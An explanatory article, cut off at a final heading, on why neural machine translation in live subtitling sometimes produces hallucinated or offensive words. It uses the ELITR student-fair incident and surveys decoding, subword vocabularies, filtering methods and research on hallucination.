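# Unexpected and offensive output from neural machine translation in live use

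## A wrong word on a public screen, and how neural translation works

Machine translation is the translation of text or speech by software. The dominant method today is neural machine translation (NMT), which uses a neural network, a large mathematical function that engineers fit to examples. The network generates the translation piece by piece, with each piece based on the original sentence and the translation so far. The results are mostly fluent and often good. Occasionally, though, a system produces fluent words that are unrelated to the original, and some of those words are offensive. An editor can catch them in a document, but in live subtitling the audience usually reads them before an editor can.

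*The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (Kocmi, Macháček and Bojar, 2021) describes an incident from the first test that ELITR held before a real audience, at an international event for high school students. ELITR (European Live Translator) was an EU research project on live subtitling that ran from January 2019 to March 2022. Romanian students were presenting their mock company in English on the main stage, while a screen behind them showed automatic translations into five languages. The students in the audience started laughing, pointing at the screen and taking photos, which they shared on social networks. The presenters had no idea what was happening.

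Czech students had spotted an inappropriate word on the Czech part of the screen. Kocmi and colleagues describe it only as a three-letter word beginning with g, and say it was "probably" the one the audience reacted to. An apology from the ELITR team satisfied the Romanian students, but the book warns of more serious mishaps.

The output was already very poor by then, partly because of bad sound, the speakers' accent and faulty speech recognition. Under a photo of the Czech screen, Kocmi and colleagues remark that the text was unrelated to the source and looked like nonsense from a Czech bigram language model. A bigram language model, one of the simplest text generators, picks each word based only on the one before, so neighbouring words fit together but the whole text is meaningless. The system on stage was neural, so this is only a comparison, but it is apt because a bigram model generates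 text without a source sentence.

Macháček, Kratochvíl and colleagues (2019), in *A Speech Test Set of Practice Business Presentations with Additional Relevant Texts*, recorded 39 short pitches at an international fair of student firms in the Czech Republic. This was almost certainly the fair where the incident happened, because they ran a "clearest voice" contest there, and the ELITR blog post that the book cites for the incident takes its name from such a contest. None of the 61 speakers was a native speaker of English, and live music and announcements from the main stage leaked into the headset microphones. The best speech recogniser had a mean word error rate of about 46 percent. (This is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to correct the automatic transcript, divided by the length of the correct one.) Google's recogniser returned nothing for at least half of the recordings,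 and Microsoft's failed on all of them. These figures come from 90-second pitches and do not measure the errors in the main-stage transcript, but they make it easy to believe that the translation model was working from a text in which a large share of the words were wrong.

In the book, Kocmi and colleagues draw the technical lesson that neural networks are "very creative", which they mean as both a strength and a risk. A neural system can produce real words that would not appear in any fixed vocabulary drawn from its training data. It can also produce inappropriate words that people can hardly anticipate or detect with rules. "Creative" is a loose word for this behaviour, and explaining it requires looking at how such a system learns and picks its words.

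### From paired sentences to probabilities

Neural translation systems learn from a parallel corpus, a collection of texts in which each sentence is paired with its translation. English and German have millions of these sentence pairs, while many other language combinations have a few thousand or fewer (Stap, 2025, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*). Some pairs come from professional translations, such as those of European Parliament proceedings or United Nations documents. Because professional translation is expensive, researchers also collect pairs automatically from multilingual websites.

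In training, the network receives a source sentence (the sentence to be translated) and the target sentence paired with it in the corpus. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that the network gives that target sentence a higher probability. Nobody supplies a dictionary or a grammar. The standard training objective is a sum of log-probabilities over the corpus, with no term for politeness or for the harm a mistake would do.

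The network usually has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each word or fragment of the source sentence into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding words. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a kitten that crawled over the room "because it was hungry", where the numbers for "it" have to encode that "it" is the kitten. The decoder then writes the translation from left to right. At each step it uses the encoder's numbers and the target prefix, which is the part of the translation already written. It draws on both through attention, a weighted average whose weights are recomputed at each step and determine how much each source position and each earlier target position contributes.

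At each step, the model computes a score for every item in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Most of the items are subwords, which are pieces of text ranging from a single character to a whole word. The model can combine them to write words that aren't in its vocabulary.

In symbols, with x for the source sentence, y for the target sentence and yₜ for its t-th piece:

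p(y | x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, each of which depends on the source x and the pieces before it. If we delete x from the right-hand side, we get a language model of the target language, like the Czech bigram model in the photo caption but far more capable. The source is available at every step, but the formula doesn't fix how much it affects each prediction. A model may rely heavily on x for a name or a number but hardly at all for the second half of a stock phrase, where ignoring the source is reasonable.

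### Beam search

The formula scores a proposed translation, but finding a good one is a separate and large problem. Kocmi and colleagues calculate that an alphabet of 29 characters and a limit of 50 characters already allow about 13 × 10⁷² different strings. Hundreds of thousands of these may be good translations of a given sentence, and many of them differ more from one another than from a bad translation. In one of their examples, dropping one letter turns "they" into "hey" and ruins an otherwise correct question.

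No system can score all the candidates. The simplest shortcut is greedy search, which takes the most probable piece at each step and never revises that choice. Beam search keeps a fixed number, k, of unfinished translations. At each step it extends each of them with every possible next piece, multiplies the probabilities, and keeps the k most probable results. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Neural Machine Translation* that beam search with k = 1 is the same as greedy search.

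This example uses the German sentence "Wir danken Ihnen" ("We thank you") and a beam of two. The probabilities below are invented, each word counts as one piece, and the end-of-sentence marker is left out.

| Step | Best candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Thanks" 0.50; "We" 0.40 | both |
| 2 | "We thank" 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36; "Thanks to" 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20; "Thanks for" 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 | "We thank", "Thanks to" |
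| 3 | "We thank you" 0.36 × 0.90 = 0.324; "Thanks to you" 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | "We thank you" |

Greedy search would have chosen "Thanks" at the first step, because 0.50 is more than 0.40, and would have ended with "Thanks to you", which is good English but means something else. For this reason, the lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) present beam search as a compromise between greedy search and exact search, which takes too much computation to be practical.

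Real systems add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, and according to Stap they typically keep between four and ten candidates. Widening the beam past a certain point often makes translations worse, an effect researchers call the beam search curse. So the sentence the model rates as most probable is not reliably the best translation.

Beam search compares candidates with each other and has no minimum score. Softmax always spreads a total probability of one over the vocabulary, so there is always a best candidate. If the speech recogniser passes on a string of unclear syllables, the best first word might get a probability of 0.03 and the next best 0.02, and the search would keep those two and carry on as usual. The audience sees the chosen words without their probabilities. Unless the designers have added a separate check, a sentence that scored barely higher than thousands of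 others looks the same on the screen as one with a probability close to one.

### What older systems could not write

Earlier rule-based systems used dictionaries and grammars that specialists wrote by hand, so they could output a word only if somebody had put it in the dictionary or written a rule that formed it. Natural language has too many irregularities for this to work well, so researchers turned to methods that learn from parallel text.

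The most successful statistical method before neural networks was phrase-based translation. *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation* (Koehn, Och and Marcu, 2003) set out an influential form of it. The system searched a parallel corpus for pairs of short word sequences that seemed to translate each other, and stored them in a table with a probability for each pair. The German "es gibt" (literally "it gives"), for example, was paired with "there is". With 320,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament and phrases of up to four words, the table grew to about 3.15 million distinct pairs. To translate a sentence, the system cut it into phrases, looked each one up and put the English entries in order. It used a language model, which scored sequences of three words, to favour combinations that read well.

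Two features of this design are relevant to the incident in front of the Czech students. First, every phrase in the output came from a stored entry, so an organiser worried about a particular word could in principle search the table and delete it. Second, the system marked each source word as translated once a phrase had covered it, and finished a translation only when every source word was marked. A standard neural decoder keeps no such record and stops when it selects the end marker, even if part of the source has not been translated.

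Phrase-based systems could still produce offensive output. The phrase table contained whatever the automatic alignment had produced, including odd phrases such as "house the", and a vulgar entry could surface in the wrong place. But people could inspect all the possible phrases in advance. Tan and colleagues, however, describe statistical translation as far from satisfactory because it could not handle dependencies between distant words. Neural systems quickly replaced it, and few users would want to go back. The change also brought the creativity that Kocmi and colleagues write about, because a neural decoder composes its output from fragments and has no finite list of phrases to check beforehand.

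### Speech as the source, and three kinds of error

Translation at live events usually relies on a cascade, in which automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns speech into text and a separate model translates that text. ELITR worked this way. The design is simple, but the translation model has no access to the speaker's voice. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) notes that emphasis and meaningful pauses are lost. Recognition errors also reach the translation model, which can't check a strange transcript against the audio.

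Testing components separately does not show how the whole system will behave. *ELITR Multilingual Live Subtitling* (Bojar, Macháček and colleagues, 2021) describes the task as building a system for real users from components that had each been tested only in the laboratory. According to the project's own summary to the EU, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, quality varied with the sound, accent, topic and languages, and in less favourable situations the output was insufficient for its purpose.

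Direct systems, which translate speech into text without a separate transcript, have existed for years, and language models that accept audio are now serious competitors, but the cascade has held its place. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) found cascades the most reliable overall, although speech language models coped better with noise, which was one of the difficulties at the student fair. On speech full of hesitations and restarts, *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) also found cascades ahead among open-source systems, though commercial systems scored highest. The cascade's weaknesses therefore still matter in practice, even if the components used in 2019 do not.

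The words on the screen can be wrong in several distinct ways. Suppose a German speaker announces "Der Zug kommt um neun an" ("The train arrives at nine").

- **Mistranslation** is a wrong rendering of something that is in the source. "The train leaves at nine" gets the verb wrong, but one can still see where each word came from.
- **Hallucination** is output, usually fluent, that the source does not support. "All our rooms have a view of the sea" would be an extreme case, since nothing in it goes back to the announcement.
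- **Added toxicity** is offensive content in the translation that was not in the source, as in "The idiots arrive at nine".

Added toxicity refers to the effect of the words on a reader, while mistranslation and hallucination refer to their relation to the source, so added toxicity can overlap with either. In "The idiots arrive at nine", the word "idiots" is both added toxicity and a mistranslation of "Zug". An insult in an invented sentence would be both added toxicity and a hallucination. A subtitle that reproduces a speaker's swearing is not added toxicity, even if it is unwelcome.

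In a cascade, "the source" can mean either the speech or the transcript. When the recogniser mishears a harmless phrase as an insult, as happened with a personal name at another ELITR test, the translation model may translate the insult accurately. The translation is then correct relative to the transcript, but the audience compares it with what the person said, which contained no insult.

The word on the Czech screen was presumably added toxicity in this second sense, since the Romanian students would hardly have used it in a presentation of their company. It is less clear how far the translation model was to blame. Kocmi and colleagues say that the translation network produced "random nonsense words", which points to hallucination, though the output was apparently not even fluent. But they do not give the English sentence or the recogniser's transcript alongside the Czech text, so nobody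 can tell how much of the nonsense was already in the translation model's input.

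## Building words from fragments, and why word lists miss some of them

A decoder can produce only what it can assemble from its vocabulary. The first neural translation systems had a vocabulary of whole words, typically 10,000 to 90,000 according to Kocmi and colleagues, and output an "unknown" symbol for any other word. Subwords removed that limit by letting systems build words from fragments. This open vocabulary is a large part of what the book means by "creative", and it makes the output harder to screen.

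### What a fixed vocabulary loses

Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) made this change in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* so that neural systems could translate rare words without a separate dictionary. The German half of their training corpus had about 100 million words and 1.75 million different word forms. A vocabulary of 50,000 would leave out 97 percent of those forms. Even a vocabulary with all 1.75 million forms would have lacked 1,079 of the words in one of their news test sets.

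They also examined a sample of 100 rare words from the German data. Of these, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, and the rest included a few loanwords and regular derivations. A competent translator can often translate such words without having seen them before. "Solar system" is *Sonnensystem*, from the words for "sun" and "system", and a name needs only copying, or respelling in another alphabet. Inflection creates more rare words in languages like Czech, where a noun's ending changes with case and number. Kocmi and colleagues cite a Czech word that appears in the first 50,000 sentences of a corpus, but some of its forms are missing even from 50 million sentences.

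The unknown symbol greatly lowered scores on rare words. A word-based English–German system with 500,000 German words scored 20.4 percent on them, against 41.8 percent for the best subword system. (The score, F1, combines the share of the system's words that appear in a human translation with the share of the human translation's words that the system produced.) Adding a dictionary to fill the gaps raised the word-based system to 36.8 percent. On German words absent from the training data, the dictionary version slightly outscored subwords, because many of these words were names it could copy unchanged. Copying fails in Russian, which has a different alphabet, and the subword system scored 18.3 percent on unseen Russian words, against 6.6 percent for the dictionary version.

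### Byte-pair encoding on four words

Sennrich and colleagues took their method, byte-pair encoding (BPE), from a data compression algorithm of 1994. It builds the vocabulary before the translation model is trained, simply by counting which symbols stand next to each other. Suppose that a corpus contains "low" five times, "lowest" twice, "newer" six times and "wider" three times. (The words come from the paper's own example, but the counts are invented.)

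Every word starts as a sequence of characters followed by an end-of-word marker, written here as a raised dot. The algorithm finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, joins that pair into a new symbol throughout the corpus, and counts the pairs again.

| Merge | Commonest pair | Count | The four words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w e r · / w i d e r · |
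| 1 | e + r | 9 | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w er · / w i d er · |
| 2 | er + · | 9 | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w er· / w i d er· |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo w · / lo w e s t · / n e w er· / w i d er· |
| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low · / low e s t · / n e w er· / w i d er· |

The first and third merges were each chosen from a tie, but the choice does not affect the last row. Three more merges would turn "newer·", the most frequent word, into a single symbol. In general, common words end up whole and rare ones stay in pieces. The designer chooses only the number of merges, and the vocabulary consists of the original characters plus one new symbol per merge. The toy vocabulary has 15 entries after four merges, while Sennrich and colleagues used up to 89,500 merges.

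The corpus does not contain the word "lower", but applying the four merges to it in order gives "low" and "er·", which are both in the vocabulary. A decoder can therefore produce "lower" by choosing "low" and then "er·". It can also produce "lowder" from "low", "d" and "er·". The vocabulary does not distinguish the English word from the invented one, so the system relies on the network's probabilities to keep its output to real words.

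Those probabilities usually work, but not always. One of the 2015 systems translated "asinine situation" as *Asinin-Situation*, which looks German but isn't a German word (the human translator wrote *dumme Situation*). Another turned "rakfisk", a Norwegian fish dish, into Russian letters that spell "prafisk". Sennrich and colleagues traced this error to training pairs such as "prakriti", which the merges had split differently in the two languages, so that the English piece "rak" lined up with the Russian piece "pra". A system that learned its merges from both languages together avoided the mistake.

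Even that system was unreliable with new words. Of the German words it produced that were absent from the training data, only 38.6 percent matched the human translation. Some of the others may have been acceptable alternatives, but surely not all. *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for automatic translation metrics, includes a set of nonsense words because one wrong subword can produce a word that does not exist, or in principle a rude one.

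### What current models use

BPE is still the de facto standard for language models, according to *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026). The main alternative, the unigram method, works top-down and tends to split words in ways that better match their grammatical parts, but it requires more computation and is harder to implement.

The original 2015 method started its merges from characters, so it failed on any character outside its vocabulary, such as those in a name written in a foreign script. The version that *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes starts from bytes instead. Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 possible values. An unaccented English letter takes one byte and the Czech letter ř takes two. Because the vocabulary includes all 256 bytes, a model can write any character.

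Designers can choose almost any vocabulary size. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, built BPE vocabularies ranging from 256 entries to more than a million. As the vocabulary grows, more words become single units, so the same text needs fewer pieces. The small pieces remain available, so the system can still build words that have no entry of their own.

Some researchers would rather drop subwords. *Bolmo* (2025) presents byte-based models that perform about as well as good subword models, but notes that all leading language models still relied on subwords. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses single bytes throughout the network. This would simplify one part of the control problem, because a model that writes single bytes can write a given string in only one way, rather than the many ways available to a subword model.

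### One word, many sequences

An n-letter word can be segmented in up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, because each of the n − 1 gaps between its letters can be either cut or left intact. This gives 16 segmentations for a five-letter word and 128 for an eight-letter word. These are upper limits, since a model can use only the pieces in its vocabulary. *What Language is This?* (2026) gives the example of "hello", which a model can write as "he" plus "llo" or as "hell" plus "o".

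In ordinary use, the alternative segmentations hardly matter. BPE always splits a given text the same way, so the network trains on one standard segmentation. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that this segmentation is usually the most probable and accounts for nearly all of the text's probability. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) reports the same, but notes that the model can still produce the other segmentations, so a string's full probability has to include them.

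If software forbids the sequence "hell", "o", whatever made "hello" a likely word is still there, and the decoder can still produce it by starting with "he". Forbidding the piece "hell" by itself would interfere with a harmless greeting.

Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, encountered this problem with MinTox, a method for removing added toxicity. When the software banned the offensive Catalan word *porqueria* (roughly "filth") as "por", "quer", "ia", the decoder wrote it as "por", "qu", "eria". The word came back in all 17 translations that had originally contained it. For translations out of English, they put the share of words that returned in another segmentation at 6.4 percent on one test set and 9.4 percent on another. They suggest banning every possible segmentation, which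 would close this particular gap.

### Closing the vocabulary, banning sequences, masking the text

A **closed output vocabulary** restores the word list that people could inspect in phrase-based systems. If an organiser deletes a word, the decoder has no other way to produce it. But someone has to find and delete the offensive words, since a list of half a million word forms taken from the web will include them. The larger drawback is that the system can't produce names, compounds and inflected forms that are missing from the list. At a fair where students introduce themselves and their companies, names are much of what the audience wants to read. One could also keep subwords and let them form only words from an approved dictionary, but the system still couldn't produce a new company name.

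**Banning sequences during decoding** keeps the open vocabulary but sets the probability of particular continuations to zero. MinTox first translates freely, then checks the result against a list of offensive words. If the translation contains a listed word and the source contains none, MinTox translates the sentence again with that word banned. In translation from English speech into text in 35 languages, this cut the share of outputs with a listed word from 0.488 to 0.082 percent. BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation, barely changed.

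These figures somewhat overstate the method's success, because the same lists were used to ban words and to measure the result. A native speaker therefore checked 856 Spanish translations that the list had originally flagged and judged 826 of them offensive. After MinTox was applied, the list flagged 63. The native speaker judged 59 of those offensive and found another 17 that the list had missed, mostly with *burro* ("donkey") as an insult. The number of offensive translations still fell sharply, from 826 to 76.

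A ban also forces the decoder to output something else, which sometimes repairs the translation. The system had translated "stocky girl" into Spanish with a word meaning stupid, and with the ban it used *robusta*, which is correct. In a Catalan example, though, "hearing-impaired girl" became the nonsensical *una noia de l'herring*.

Broader bans block more harmless words. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had language models play the Italian version of Taboo, in which players describe a word without using certain others. One method banned every vocabulary item that shared a beginning with the stem of a forbidden word. On one card, the forbidden phrase was *per la miseria*. The method treated *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") as stems, so it blocked 2,171 items, including "permitting" and *larghezza* ("width"). It blocked an average of 469 items per card, out of a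 vocabulary of 262,145.

Their other method lets the model finish a word, compares the whole word with the forbidden stems, and goes back to the start of the word if there is a match. Because it checks the finished spelling, it doesn't matter how the model split the word. With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, no forbidden word got through, and words like *per* stayed available. As a side effect, however, about 6 percent of the descriptions from the two methods drifted from Italian into another language. Simply telling a model which words to avoid was less reliable. Without its reasoning step, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b still used a forbidden word verbatim in 16 percent of its descriptions.

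Going back takes time, which matters for live subtitles. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared similar methods on long lists of expressions that language models overuse. Banning vocabulary items was unusable with a list of 2,000 expressions, and with 8,000 the quality score fell to 28 out of 100. Going back preserved quality but reduced speed by 69 to 96 percent. The slowdown would probably be much smaller for offensive words, because a subtitling system would seldom need to go back, whereas the software in the study had to do so hundreds of times in one text.

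**Masking the finished text** is the simplest of the three controls because it requires no access to the translation model, and live products already use it. LiveVoice, a live captioning and translation service, has a *Profanity filter* in beta that replaces inappropriate words with asterisks in captions and a short bleep in translated speech. *MeetDot* (Arkhangorodsky, Chu and colleagues, 2021) masked inappropriate words in videoconferencing software using a standard keyword list.

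LiveVoice gives the example of a speaker who says "Google Sheet" indistinctly, so the software transcribes it as a swear word. The filter replaces the swear word with asterisks, and the company says the speaker's message still comes through. That is only partly true, because the audience never learns that the speaker was talking about a spreadsheet, and may assume from the asterisks that the speaker swore.

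### The cases that cause trouble

The next table shows how each of the three controls handles the kinds of words that an event might produce. Its entries apply when all three use the same list, the ban covers only the standard segmentation, and the mask compares whole words.

| Case | Closed vocabulary | Sequence ban | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed word, standard segmentation | Blocks it | Blocks it | Hides it |
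| Listed word, other segmentation | Cannot arise | Misses it | Hides it |
| Unlisted inflected form | Blocks it only if the vocabulary lacks it | Misses it | Misses it |
| New misspelling | Blocks it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Harmless use of a listed word | Blocks it | Replaces it | Hides it |
| Speaker who really swears | Blocks the word | Replaces it, unless a source check intervenes | Hides it |
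| Insult made of ordinary words | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Inflected forms are a serious gap in lists of banned words for Czech. In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation*, Jon, Variš and colleagues (2023) tested such bans in English–Czech translation. The bans usually give a word's dictionary form, and the models produced another form of the same word instead. Training with word stems reduced the problem, but it persisted in many cases. *End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (2021) describes the opposite problem, in which a required Czech term appears in the wrong form for its sentence. Costa-jussà and colleagues also found banned words reappearing in Russian. After a ban, the system produced the offensive word in the instrumental case, which was not on the list.

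Listing every form of a word would help, and it is feasible for a few dozen words. Misspellings are harder to list because there is no complete set of them. Paech and colleagues name small spelling changes as another way to get around a ban, and readers can still recognise the altered word.

Longer lists also flag more harmless words. Of the 856 Spanish translations that the list originally flagged, 30 were harmless, and one of the words responsible was "vegas". A filter that searches for strings inside words will also flag "assigned", because it contains "ass". A word may also be rude in one language and ordinary in another, as with Swedish *fart*, which means "speed". ELITR aimed at 42 target languages, so it would have needed 42 lists, each compiled by someone who knows the language well.

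Some speakers do swear, so MinTox leaves a translation alone if the source contains a listed word. Meta's *Seamless* (2023) follows the same rule. This keeps the speaker's own swearing in the translation, but if the speaker uses one mild expletive and the system adds something much worse, the addition also gets through.

The rule has another weakness in a cascade, where the software may be checking the recogniser's transcript. In the "Google Sheet" example, the transcript already contains the swear word, so a MinTox-style check would treat it as the speaker's own and leave the translation unchanged. A mask would hide the word, but it would also hide it when a speaker meant to say it. Only the sound distinguishes the recogniser's error from an intended swear word, and neither control uses the sound.

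### Could a rule have caught it?

Kocmi and colleagues doubted that rules could catch inappropriate words. Their two examples suggest that rules may work better on single words than they expected but, if anything, even less well on sentences.

The word that the Czech students probably laughed at had three letters. Someone listing Czech words that amuse teenagers could well have thought of it, and all its inflected forms would fit on a few lines, so it would have been easy to detect. But many words that make teenagers giggle also have a proper use, and filtering by a word list would remove both uses. An organiser might accept losing the proper uses for an afternoon at a student fair, but hardly for a debate in parliament.

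The other example is the misheard name from an ELITR test without an audience. Instead of a polite form of address, the recogniser wrote, "As for my girl, she is the floor of yours." Every word is ordinary, and a list that blocked "girl" or "floor" would make subtitles useless. Nobody could have listed the whole sentence beforehand either. None of the three controls would have stopped it. The error came from speech recognition, not from how a translation model builds words.

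A translation can be socially wrong even when it contains no word that a list could catch. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) tested ten translation set-ups on 5,624 scenes from film and television dialogue in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. All ten did best on content, worse on tone and intent, and worst on social fit. One example was Google Translate's Korean version of an Indonesian line about being unable to change the past. It ranked in the top quarter on an automatic metric but met only 2 of 23 requirements because it sounded too cold. A language model judged the translations, and coldness is not an insult, so this is weak evidence of how often such subtitles offend people.

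The incident on the main stage is weaker evidence about subwords than the remark about creativity suggests. A common three-letter word needs no open vocabulary. It may well have been a single unit in the system's vocabulary, and an old-fashioned list of the 50,000 most common Czech words could have contained it too. Invented words elsewhere on the screen would be better evidence. The book does mention "random nonsense words", but this could mean either non-words or real words in a senseless order. The comparison with a bigram model, which normally strings together existing words, fits the second reading better. Only a record of the pieces that the decoder chose could settle the matter. In either case, an open vocabulary explains only how the decoder was able to write the word, not why that word scored higher than anything to do with the students' company.

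## Why a translation model can ignore the source sentence

A translation model scores each possible next word using the source sentence and the target prefix, the words it has written so far. After "Thank you for your", the prefix alone makes "attention" or "help" likely, and the model needs the source only to choose between them. This normally works well, but it fails when the source provides little usable information, because the prefix can then determine the next word almost by itself.

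Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested a German–English model trained only on medical texts. Given a line from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to the deniers"), the model produced a fluent but wrong translation, "Do not drive or use machines." The opening "Do not" fits the German *nicht*, but the rest is a stock warning from medicine leaflets. In the training data, "drive or use machines" probably followed "Do not" far more often than anything related to the rare word *Ableugner* did.

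Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, suggest that the problem starts with the numbers the encoder produces. If a source sentence is unlike anything in the training data, its numbers may also be unlike any the decoder was trained to use. The decoder can still predict which English words follow one another, because it was trained extensively to do so, and the output therefore stays fluent. A transcript full of recognition errors would presumably have much the same effect as an unfamiliar subject.

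### How ALTI+ estimates the source contribution

The source contribution is the estimated share of the influence on each output word that comes from the source sentence rather than from the target prefix, the words already written. The two shares add up to one, so the source contribution for the first word, which has no prefix, is one by definition.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much the source contributes to each prediction as a translation proceeds. In their English–French models, the source contribution fell as the translation grew longer. They regard this as normal, because a longer prefix (the translation so far) leaves less doubt about which source words come next and gives the decoder more text to keep grammatical. When they replaced the prefix with the beginning of an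 unrelated sentence, the source contribution dropped sharply, even if that beginning was a single token (one item of the model's vocabulary, usually a subword). Models trained on more sentence pairs, up to 30 million, relied more on the source.

They used a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the score of the chosen word and distributes it backwards through the network. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, introduced ALTI+, which works forwards. It relies on the fact that a neural network of this kind processes text in layers. In each layer, the new list of numbers for a position is, apart from a constant, a sum of parts, with one part for each position that feeds into it. ALTI+ treats a part as influential if it lies close to the total:

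cⱼ = max(0, ‖v‖ − dⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖v‖ − dₖ)

Here v is the total, ‖v‖ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and dⱼ is the distance between v and part j, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Suppose v is (3, 1), the sum of the parts (2, 1) and (1, 0). Then ‖v‖ is 4, the distances are 1 and 3, and the contributions are 3/4 and 1/4.

ALTI+ then combines the layers. It multiplies the contributions along each path through the network and adds up the paths. In the decoder, every layer draws both on the encoder's output and on the decoder's own previous layer. Imagine a decoder with two layers and these invented shares:

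1. The first layer takes 40 percent from the source and 60 percent from the prefix.
2. The second layer takes 30 percent directly from the source and 70 percent from the first layer's output, of which 40 percent came from the source.
3. The source contribution is therefore 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58, and the prefix accounts for the other 0.42.

Attention weights are misleading, though easier to read off than ALTI+ contributions. Models often attend heavily to the marker at the end of the source sentence, which contributes almost nothing to the output. Ferrando and colleagues interpret this as a way for the decoder to skip the source and use the prefix. When compared with human word alignments, the attention weights had an error rate of 47.7 percent and the ALTI+ contributions had one of 38.8 percent, which is still high.

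To study hallucinations, Ferrando and colleagues added an "unknown word" token to the target prefix of a German–English model. They kept the cases where this turned a decent translation into one that had almost nothing in common with it. In these cases, the model largely ignored the source. This is a fairly easy test, though, because they disturbed the prefix themselves, and the interesting question is what happens when a model goes wrong without interference. ALTI+ can estimate how much of a word came from the source, but it leaves out the final softmax step, which weighs vocabulary items against each other, so it can't explain why the model chose that word over another.

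They also noticed that the source contributed little when a multilingual model translated from English into Zulu and Xhosa, which have little training data. It contributed more in translation into French and Spanish, and in the opposite direction, into English. This may be because the model handles a prefix in a rare language much like a disturbed one, but they leave the question open. *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (2024) has since applied ALTI+ to systems that translate speech without a transcript.

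### Small changes to the input

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that a minor change to the source sentence can produce a translation unrelated to it. (Later papers list Katherine Lee as first author and cite the work as "Lee et al.") The researchers inserted one token into a sentence that the model had translated acceptably, then translated it again. If the new translation shared almost no words with the old one, they counted it as a hallucination.

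*Hallucination*, a web page that summarises the study, reports that the researchers could make the main model hallucinate on 73 percent of the sentences in a German–English test set with greedy search, and on 48 percent with beam search. The researchers tried many different tokens in several positions, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. The main model was also a recurrent network, a design that the attention-based Transformer has since replaced in translation. A very small Transformer hallucinated on about 15 percent of the sentences.

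The best remedy was to add perturbed copies of all the sentences to the training data, but this helped mainly against the token types and positions the model had seen in training. The study showed that the fault exists and is easy to trigger, but did not explain why it affects some sentences and not others.

Larger models show the effect too, though apparently less often. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, trained an English–Chinese model on 18 million sentence pairs. They then took 50,000 sentences and misspelled words, capitalised words or inserted a token. Misspellings produced 623 hallucinations, capitalisation produced 270 and insertions produced 1,307. The model translated one misspelled source, which began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election", as a notice that administrators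 may keep or delete the comments they are responsible for.

Speech recognisers also add, drop and distort words, so the finding is directly relevant to live subtitles. The comparison is not exact, because a recogniser usually replaces the right word with another real word and rarely produces a misspelling.

### Unfamiliar subject matter

Müller and colleagues trained a German–English model on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences and tested it on unaltered sentences from software manuals and interfaces, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. One subtitle read "Aber geh subtil dabei vor" ("But be subtle about it"). The translation began "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

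For comparison, a phrase-based system was trained on the same data. Outside medicine, both systems had poor scores on the automatic metric BLEU, averaging 11.7 for the neural system and 11.8 for the phrase-based one. A manual check of 100 sentences per subject showed that the systems failed in different ways. The checker rated fluency and adequacy separately, without knowing which system had produced each translation. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent.

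| Translation | Hallucinations, medical texts | Hallucinations, other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 2% | 35% |
| Phrase-based | 1% | 4% |
| Human reference | 2% | 2% |

The checker also classed 2 percent of the human translations (last row) as hallucinations, so the neural system's 2 percent on medical texts is no higher than the noise in the ratings. Most of the phrase-based system's translations of unfamiliar sentences were also inadequate, but they were usually broken enough for a reader to notice. On the Koran, only 2 percent of its translations were fluent, against 36 percent for the neural system.

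Unknown words can explain only part of the problem. About 20 percent of the words in the software texts had not occurred in training, slightly more than in the Koran and the subtitles, yet both systems did much better on the software texts. The other subjects weren't simply too hard, either. A neural model trained on all five subjects raised the average on these four from 11.7 to 35.4, although the Koran and the subtitles stayed below 20.

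The 35 percent figure comes from an extreme test, since few organisers would use a purely medical system for film dialogue. But *Progressive Translation* (2023) used the same definition and again found hallucinations more pronounced on unfamiliar subjects. A student firm's pitch is not much like the parliamentary debates and UN documents that are among the standard sources of training data.

### Practising only with perfect prefixes

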